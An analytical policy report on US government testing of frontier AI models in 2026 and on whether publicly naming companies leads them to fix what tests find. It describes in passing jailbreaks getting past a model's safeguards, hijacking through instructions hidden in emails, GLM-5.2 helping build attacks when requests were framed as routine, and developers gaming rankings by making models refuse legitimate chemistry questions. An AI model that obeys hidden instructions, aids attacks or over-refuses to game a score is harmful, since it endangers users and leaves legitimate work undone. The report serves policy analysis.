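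Less than a year before the test that produced the 8 per cent figure, CAISI used public jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of a leading American model in most cases. The two results show how much such figures depend on which attack the tester picks. They don't show how much American safeguards had improved, because CAISI used different models and attacks in the two tests.

CAISI next assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. CAISI found that it improved on previous open-weight models but trailed leading American models on cyber and software tasks, including older ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. It was heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at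 the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks in five areas. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier. According to Digital Today, V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model. On CAISI's scale, that means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are a little over three times Kimi K2.5's.

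CAISI works out the "months behind" figure by finding the American model with about the same overall ability and checking its release date. The results for V4 Pro and for GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in the summer, can be presented the same way.

| Chinese model | Released | American model of similar ability | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 8 months |
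| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | June 2026 | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |

The gaps for GLM-5.2 are the months between the release dates. They suggest that Chinese developers were catching up in 2026, but two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend. The measure also assumes that developers release models soon after they develop the capabilities. American companies sometimes hold a strong model back, which makes their lead look shorter than it is.

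The Kimi K3 result from July shows how much a single number can leave out. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 had therefore done less than half the work when it reached step 17. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four American models had already done so in earlier tests, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

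### A service to buyers or advocacy for American products?

Some people see these reports as a public service. A business can download and run GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro without signing a contract, and it may know very little about the risks. An article in Just Security, a US journal on law and security policy, argued for publishing tests of Chinese models on the grounds that their developers don't conduct or document rigorous evaluations as American developers do. On this view, a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

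CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 supports this. CAISI tested the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. Z.ai had published no results on any of these. CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems that developers may have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 75 against 87 for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that no developer had seen, it scored 42 against 61. A company deciding which model should write its software could use these results, and could not have got them from Z.ai.

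CAISI also reported results favorable to Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, it never refused to help develop a working attack when testers framed the request as an ordinary technical task, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models.

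The case for calling the reports advocacy starts with the centre's purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives the centre tasks that include assessing "the state of international SI competition", looking for malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and helping to secure American dominance of international technical standards. Politicians have used the results to promote American AI. After the DeepSeek report Lutnick announced that American AI dominated, and after the Kimi K3 report he posted that the United States continued to lead.

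The design of the tests can also favour American products, at least when buyers use the results to choose a model. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, so the versions on sale may refuse some of the same security work. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards to turn off, because it ran on CAISI's servers.

CAISI's measurements look honest so far, but its choice of which models to report on publicly looks one-sided. It reports margins of error, credits Chinese models for their strengths and explains its methods in enough detail for others to challenge them. But an American hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT gets no comparable report on the weaknesses of either. If the government only wanted to help buyers, it would start with the products most American buyers use.

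This could have happened without anybody intending to promote American companies. CAISI depends on American developers' consent for early access, and a harsh public report might make a company less willing to hand over its next model. A harsh report on Z.ai doesn't carry that risk, so an agency in this position would probably publish more about Chinese models even if its staff didn't care who was winning.

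### Executive Order 14409 and the order to stop publishing

The change in 2026 began on 2 June, when Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create two things, in consultation with the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. It assigns no role to CAISI by name.

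The agencies first had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The process includes a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Trump made no provision for sharing the assessments with the public, or even for telling the public which models had crossed the threshold.

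The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. This limited release may come some time before the public one. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

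Access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. A developer would want these to stop officials from leaking its model or methods. Trump left open whether these requirements also stop the government from publishing its own test results. He barred officials from using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

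A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. All of the coverage, including a reprint in the Hindustan Times and summaries in other outlets, rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, and the government did not publicly confirm the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave it.

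The reported reason was security, as officials increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That worry is about the models themselves and doesn't by itself show that a table of scores would help an attacker. The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

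Gizmodo also describes the instruction as a pause while the administration put the order into effect. If so, CAISI might have expected to resume once the new framework was ready, which it was by the beginning of August. But the two reports on Chinese models came out in July, and no similar reports on American models followed. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for results that suited them. The administration has not explained the difference.

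OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI just before the Journal's report. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the whole field of AI testing.

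Budd did not oppose secrecy in general. He supported the order's aim of protecting infrastructure, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. His main examples of useful publication were CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which he thought helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He did not ask for the results of tests on named American companies. The government could satisfy much of his letter by publishing only the reports on Chinese models.

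### A confidential framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News reported that outsiders could not tell what standards companies had to meet. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The public therefore learned about the review from OpenAI, which chose how to describe it and, under the framework, could have kept it private.

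The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The center's Tim Harper argued that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that brings legal cases against abuses of executive power, made a freedom-of-information request for the framework and then sued to get it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received the documents from the group in mid-September. The government had released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything on them. Readers could learn little beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

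The government's quick reply surprised Marcus, and Protect Democracy expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more documents. So far the case has established that records about the framework exist and that officials will disclose some of them under legal pressure, but it has not revealed any of the criteria the government uses to judge models.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu made a narrower criticism in October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). She accepted that the cyber benchmark should stay classified, but objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no one outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, should check the assessments. These centres depend much less on AI developers for money than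 a private testing company would. She also wanted NIST to publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, since early access to the strongest models is valuable and no company can find out how to qualify.

Liu's proposal would make the classified results more reliable without making them public. It addresses the concern that the NSA might be wrong, but does little to help buyers or voters who want to know what the agency found.

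### The new name and the DualChem benchmark

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, directing the government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which technology companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The promises listed in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, do not include publishing anything the auditors find.

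NIST adopted the new term almost at once. Its general topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which began under the old label, was last changed on 30 September 2026. CAISI became CAISSI within about two weeks. The centre remained responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities, while the NSA kept the classified cyber benchmark.

The centre's name next appeared on a published test in October, but a private company, Scale AI, released it. Scale supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The test, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, is the first product of a research agreement that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject because of its importance for national security, and a Scale researcher worked with the centre's staff.

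Scale's DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Most existing tests instead ask for something plainly harmful and check whether the model refuses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67 per cent.

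Scale also checked whether the models refused more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, and answered more often when the reverse was true, as a careful model should. It found no such pattern. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually still answered.

FedScoop's article names none of the 30 models, including the one with the best score. Its figures are pooled, so they show an industry-wide problem but not which companies should fix it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's relations with government, said that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale had no details to share about other work with the centre.

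### The position in November

On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

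The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since then. Without a permanent director, the centre is badly placed to argue with the White House about publication, whatever its staff think.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. If officials use the results inside government, better funding might lead to better tests, but outsiders could not check whether anyone had softened the conclusions.

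Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected to the lack of public explanation more than to any particular decision, saying that decisions of such consequence should be "rationalized in the public eye". The Associated Press reported no suppressed or altered findings, so the critics are concerned about what the new arrangement makes possible.

The centre published reports in July and guidance on incidents in November, so the claim that it has stopped publishing is a little too broad. On 24 November, the centre's page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news and updates, four months after its release.

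## Does naming companies in public make them fix what a test finds?

The main argument for publishing results by name is that it creates market discipline, meaning pressure from buyers, investors and rivals who can see how a company's product performed. For this to work, those people must see the result, and then buyers must choose another supplier or critics must complain loudly enough to embarrass the company. The company must lose sales or reputation, or expect to, and improve the product in response. The improvement must also be real, because a company under pressure can sometimes raise its score without changing the product much.

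Supporters of confidential testing can accept all of this and still doubt that the publicity was necessary. A developer that learns of a flaw in private may fix it anyway, because it fears lawsuits or wants a better product. Measuring what publicity adds would require comparing companies named in public with similar companies that received the same findings in private. The main studies of AI companies don't include that comparison, so most of the evidence covers one or two of the steps between public naming and a fix.

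### Do companies act as if buyers are watching?

Face recognition vendors do fix what public tests find. On 13 August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its "top performance" in NIST's identification test. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists the company's claims, including first place in every mugshot scenario, one of them a search of 12 million people, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa photographs than the algorithm it submitted in 2025. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that ROC, an American rival, had claimed the top spot among American developers the year before.

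Vendors evidently expect somebody to care about their rank. But a press release takes little effort, and neither announcement shows that a customer changed supplier. Many customers require a NIST result in their contracts, which is better evidence that they care about the tests. However, a customer who asks only for a result rewards a company for entering the test, however low it ranks.

ROC's claim also shows how a ranking can become less effective. NIST publishes many lists, based on different photographs and measures, so a vendor that trails the leaders overall can advertise the one list, or the one national comparison, in which it comes first.

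### Why did face recognition errors fall?

NIST's own record is the most obvious evidence that public testing works. In April 2014 it published results for algorithms that companies had submitted the previous October. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) repeated the same search for mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people and compared the best algorithms from each test.

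| How the search failed | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was not the first candidate | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) |
| The right person was not among the first 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) |
| The right person scored too low to count as a match, with the threshold set to give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for someone not in the database | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) |

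In 100,000 searches, the best software of 2013 would have failed to put the right person first about 4,100 times, and the best software of 2018 about 230 times. At least 28 developers had an algorithm in 2018 that beat the best one from 2013.

Errors have continued to fall. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for NEC, with the false alarm rate again set at one in 1,000. In 2018 the lowest miss rates at that setting were 1.6 per cent for a database of 1.6 million people and 10.7 per cent for one of 12 million. The comparison is rough, because the photographs and database size may have differed in 2024, but it suggests at least a tenfold improvement. In the same month, Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported that match rates were still improving and that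 the leading developers were mostly the usual ones.

Grother and colleagues wrote that NIST's public tests "have fostered improvements in the state of the art". They run the tests, so they have some interest in that conclusion. Publicity alone can't explain their figures, because NIST tested in public throughout but progress was much slower in the earlier years. Between 2010 and 2013, NEC cut its misses by around 30 per cent and the other active developers cut theirs by about 10 per cent. Over the next five years, the best error rate fell by about 95 per cent.

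The three researchers instead attributed it to developers replacing their older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn which features matter from very large numbers of example images. Much of that technique came from general image-recognition research, and vendors would have had good commercial reasons to adopt it even if NIST had kept every score secret.

The ranking may still have made them adopt it sooner. A vendor that kept its old method could see in NIST's table that its rivals had overtaken it, and so could its customers. Measuring this effect would require error rates for companies that NIST did not rank. According to the 2018 report, several firms claiming to do face recognition did not take part, so NIST has no scores for them. Even if it had, the comparison could mislead, because a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to enter.

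Public naming also did not remove the weak products. In 2018, error rates on a single task ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50 per cent, and NIST's researchers advised against deploying some developers' algorithms. Some of those developers may have been newcomers with no earlier score to react to. Even so, some companies were willing to appear in a public table with very poor software.

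### What happened to the companies that an audit named?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) came closer to testing the effect of naming itself. It built on Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The auditors chose photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. They sent the photographs to each company's online service, as any software developer could.

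In May 2017 Gender Shades tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. On 19 December the three companies received a version of the paper without company names, which gave them time to respond. A New York Times article made the named results public on 9 February 2018.

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on new versions of the three companies' software. They added two companies not in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, a small American face recognition firm. The table gives the share of faces that each company's software put in the wrong category. It also gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The 2018 error rates for the three companies in the first audit are the 2017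 rates minus the reported falls.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |

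Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, while those for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. Amazon's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 31.4 per cent of the time.

The named companies improved and the others lagged, but this does not show that naming made the difference. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell how fast those two were improving. Amazon might have halved its errors without any audit. Even with complete figures, two companies would be a very small comparison group, and Kairos had some exposure to the publicity, since its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

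The pattern of improvement is also weaker evidence that public naming worked than it seems. The biggest gains came where the auditors had found the biggest problem, but error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero, so almost any improvement in the software would have mainly helped the other groups.

The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and all three named companies released new versions within seven months. IBM was first, after 66 days, and Buolamwini presented its improved results alongside the original ones when the study came out. IBM had therefore done much of the work while the findings were still private, but it also knew that publication was coming, which may be why it moved so fast. The study can't separate the effect of the private warning from that of the expected publication.

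The improvements also have limits. Nobody gave the companies the photographs, but they could have used the information in the first paper to assemble the same set and tune their software to it. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from identifying the person, and in December 2019 NIST still found large differences between groups in the false match rates of most face recognition algorithms. Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, so she had a stake in showing that the first had worked.

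IBM's announcement shows how a company can lower its reported error rate by changing which answers it counts. Using its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. They counted every answer, while IBM counted only those in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident.

The audit also had effects beyond the products it tested. To address its criticism, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them, which drew a new complaint. Civil rights groups and members of Congress cited the audit in letters about police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said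 it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The protests were probably the larger cause, but the audit had given critics figures for named products.

### Surgeons and the patients they avoided

A company with a bad score can improve its work or avoid the cases that lower it. Heart surgery provides the best evidence on which of these happens, because two American states published results for named surgeons and hospitals while most other states did not.

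In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for each surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but surgeons who examine a patient know things the states' statisticians don't, and can use them to decide whom to operate on.

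*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compares changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states from 1987 to 1994. It uses the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The records cover nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients, as well as people who had bypass surgery. The study measures how ill patients had been by the hospital care they received in the year before.

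The study is convincing because it followed everyone who had a heart attack. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can turn a patient down, but a heart attack is an emergency, and the hospital has to admit whoever arrives. Dranove and his co-authors could therefore see what happened to the people whom surgeons might have declined.

After the states published the report cards, the patients who had bypasses in New York and Pennsylvania became a healthier group, by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 per cent, and the whole increase came from people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the use of angioplasty, an alternative that opens the artery with a small balloon, fell by about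 1.5 percentage points or slightly more, from a base of 8.8 per cent.

The sicker patients then did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 points on a base of 9.4 per cent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points on a base of 5.5 per cent. Deaths among them rose by 0.8 points if one assumes the report cards took effect in both states in 1993, but the rise was not statistically significant with an earlier date for New York. Hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent, but this was not significant in a comparison with only neighbouring states.

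Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, much as earlier and more favourable studies of New York had found. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in who had surgery. In a survey from the 1990s that they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons reported that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

The report cards had some good effects. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. Other researchers had found that highly rated New York hospitals and doctors gained market share and that badly rated hospitals changed how they worked. These findings support the idea that public ratings influence buyers and lead to improvement. However, the evidence on patients was mixed, as some surveys found that report cards had little influence on decisions.

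The four economists also warned against reading too much into their result, because they could observe at most the first four years. In the longer run, poor surgeons might leave the field and good ones might invest in their skills. The economists thought a different design could avoid much of the harm. If a state reported on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation, turning a patient away would not remove the patient from the figures. California and Wisconsin did publish results by illness, from less detailed hospital records. The economists found no robust sign that doctors there had changed whom they operated on, and heart attack patients had slightly fewer cases of heart failure than in states without report cards.

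Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on this research, concludes that report cards seem to improve quality, and to change which patients surgeons accept, only when the public sees them. The AI evidence lacks this comparison between public and private results. But the post's conclusion goes further than the 2003 study supports, because the study compared public report cards with no public report cards, not with the same figures delivered privately. The post is right that the incentives come together, because if publicity makes a surgeon care more about the score, it strengthens both the motive to improve and the motive to cheat.

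A face recognition company can't improve its ranking by avoiding hard cases, as the surgeons did, because NIST chooses the test photographs. An AI developer has more room to do this. If an agency ranked models by how often they gave dangerous answers about chemistry, the quickest way for a developer to raise its ranking would be to make its model refuse nearly every difficult chemistry question. That would improve the model's score but leave legitimate chemists worse off, as the sickest heart patients were. An agency can expose this by testing ordinary questions alongside risky ones and publishing both results.

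### What the banks add

American bank supervisors keep some findings secret and publish others. They rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5 on matters such as its capital and management, and forbid the bank to disclose the rating. Depositors who learned of a bad rating might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. But since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has published the results of stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession.

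In the first of these, in May 2009, the supervisors tested the 19 largest American banking groups and announced that ten of them needed to raise a combined $75 billion or so in capital. Investors could see each bank's result. The supervisors also required the ten to raise the money, so it is hard to tell from the banks' response what publicity alone would have done. Nothing the government has disclosed about CAISI's agreements gives CAISI an equivalent power. If it published a bad result, it would have to rely on market pressure and public criticism to get the company to fix the problem.

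### How often do AI developers visibly respond?

The broadest attempt to count responses from frontier developers is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports on frontier models, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and dated between March 2023 and August 2026.

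Many findings were neutral or reassuring, so the researchers kept only the 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a real safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the problem, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

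The researchers found no such company response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). They could trace some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The figure of 86 per cent is the share of dangers for which a company did not both publicly describe a suitable fix and credit the outsiders who found the problem. It would include any flaws that companies repaired quietly, or repaired publicly without giving the reason, so the true share of findings that led to a fix could be anywhere from 14 per cent to nearly all of them.

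Companies probably often fix problems without announcing it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes developers testing, fixing and retesting a model before they decide whether to release it. Fixes made at that stage often leave no public record, though OpenAI and Anthropic have credited UK AISI in their system cards.

The study also doesn't show whether publicity helped, because every finding in it was public and there are no confidential findings to compare. A public fix rate of 14 per cent is a success if private reports lead to fixes 5 per cent of the time, but may be a failure if they do so half the time. Most of the findings also weren't part of a ranking. They came from many organisations using different tests, unlike the results in NIST's single table, so they are a weak basis for pressure from rivals.

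Still, the result counts against the simple market-discipline argument that publishing a finding leads to a visible repair. A company that felt strong public pressure over a serious flaw would have good reason to announce the fix, but in most cases companies apparently felt no need to. One remedy is for evaluators to publish their recommendations and developers to publish their replies, a format that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses. Researchers could then count refusals and silences separately from unannounced repairs.

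### Do the conditions for naming hold for frontier models?

Naming seems to work best when buyers care about the quality that the test measures. Buyers of face recognition software usually do, because its failures cause them problems, such as a queue when an airline's gate rejects passengers. Even in NIST's tests, the pressure is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, such as a person wrongly matched to a suspect. NIST has published error rates by demographic group for named algorithms since 2019, yet wide gaps between groups remained in September 2026. That is what one would expect if buyers looked mainly at overall accuracy, though the gaps might have been larger without publication.

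Dangerous capabilities are an extreme case of harm to people other than the buyer. A law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger attack a water company, so it has no reason to switch supplier over a bad result. It may even prefer the model with the more alarming score if it also wants help with cyber defence. Buyers will therefore put little useful pressure on vendors over these capabilities, and any pressure would have to come from journalists, legislators, insurers or the government as a customer.

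Critics can sometimes put pressure on companies in place of buyers, as they did after Gender Shades. Gender Shades found that the software worked far better on white men, an embarrassing fact that any newspaper reader could understand. A frontier model's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles is harder to turn into a scandal, and the companies already publish similar scores themselves.

Buyers and critics also need results that they can compare. NIST makes its results comparable by running one test on every product, which frontier testers mostly don't do. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 and found that only seven specified the testers' resources, such as model access, computing power and time. Only three gave details of how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None stated when its results would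 become out of date. A low score from a team with two days and limited access may mean much less than the same score from a team with six weeks, and readers of most of these reports couldn't tell which kind of team had run the tests.

The tests are also less settled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings in which the testers tried the model. Anka Reuel, a researcher on evaluations at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation. Both institutes likewise warned in 2024 against using their o1 and Claude figures as a reliable comparison. If a government published a ranking on this basis, competing companies would have a reason, possibly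 a valid one, to dispute the test.

It also matters who does the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards and found that the developers had run 68 per cent of them. There were few outside evaluators, several companies used the same ones, and some received money from the developers they were assessing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes more broadly that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. A government agency that ran identical tests on every model would fix part of this problem, which is a reason for public testing even for those who doubt that rankings change behaviour.

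Some comparisons already cover AI companies rather than their models. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies from A+ to F in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, based partly on a survey of the companies. The grades suit critics well because they are easy to understand and report. They are also open to mild gaming, because a company can probably raise its safety framework grade by writing a better document. It is harder for outsiders to grade whether the company follows that document.

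The last condition is that improving costs the company little. IBM and Microsoft appear to have reduced their errors largely by training on more varied faces, and their software became more accurate overall, so they had a commercial reason to make it fairer. An AI developer that removes a hacking ability may lose customers who use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so market pressure can discourage removing it.

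Public naming suits safeguards better than capabilities, and it probably suits resistance to hijacking best. A business whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email may lose its own data or money, so it has a reason to buy the model that resists. Testers can run the same attacks against every product, and developers can usually make a model more resistant without making it much worse at legitimate tasks. CAISI has already published hijacking results for a named Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

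A public ranking of safeguards would need NIST's precautions against gaming. The attacks that GLM-5.2 resisted were publicly known, so any developer can train against them, and a perfect score may reflect preparation for those attacks more than strong safeguards. The ranking would be most informative if the agency kept some attacks secret, as NIST does with its photographs, and replaced them as developers learned to block them.

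## Can publishing a dangerous-capability result do harm?

Publishing an accurate test result can still help someone do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His definition excludes false information, though that can also cause harm.

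Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to AI tests. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bombs did, can be enough to encourage others to repeat it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a fact that was already public. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm and must search for the best one, so a government that publicly stresses a single threat can make that search easier. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an enemy stronger.

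But his list is very broad. It includes the embarrassment hazard, in which facts about a person or company damage their reputation, and the competitiveness hazard, in which a rival learns something useful. A bad test result can therefore be a hazard to the company that built the model without endangering anyone else. Officials who call a result "sensitive" may mean harm to the company or harm to the public. Danger to the public is a serious reason for secrecy, but embarrassment is not, and several times a year NIST publishes face recognition results that embarrass vendors.

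Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of the information outweigh the harms. He does not claim that a hazard justifies secrecy or estimate how common or serious these harms are.

### Six levels of disclosure

How much harm a result can do depends on how much of it the agency releases. Each row of this table describes a release that reveals more than the one above it.

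| What the agency publishes | What an outsider learns | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | A developer has a model strong enough to interest the government, and may release it soon | Rivals planning their own releases; a developer that wants to look responsible |
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | Officials consider the model dangerous | Spies deciding what to steal; the developer's sales staff |
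| A score band, such as "usually completes expert-level attacks" | Roughly how much help the model could give | Attackers choosing a tool; defenders deciding what to prepare for |
| An exact score beside other models' scores | Which model is best, and by how much | The same attackers and defenders, plus buyers, investors and rivals |
| The test tasks | What the government measures and what worries it | Developers who want to train for the test; attackers short of ideas; researchers who want to check the test |
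| The methods that drew out the capability or defeated the safeguards | How to do the same thing | Anyone with access to the model |

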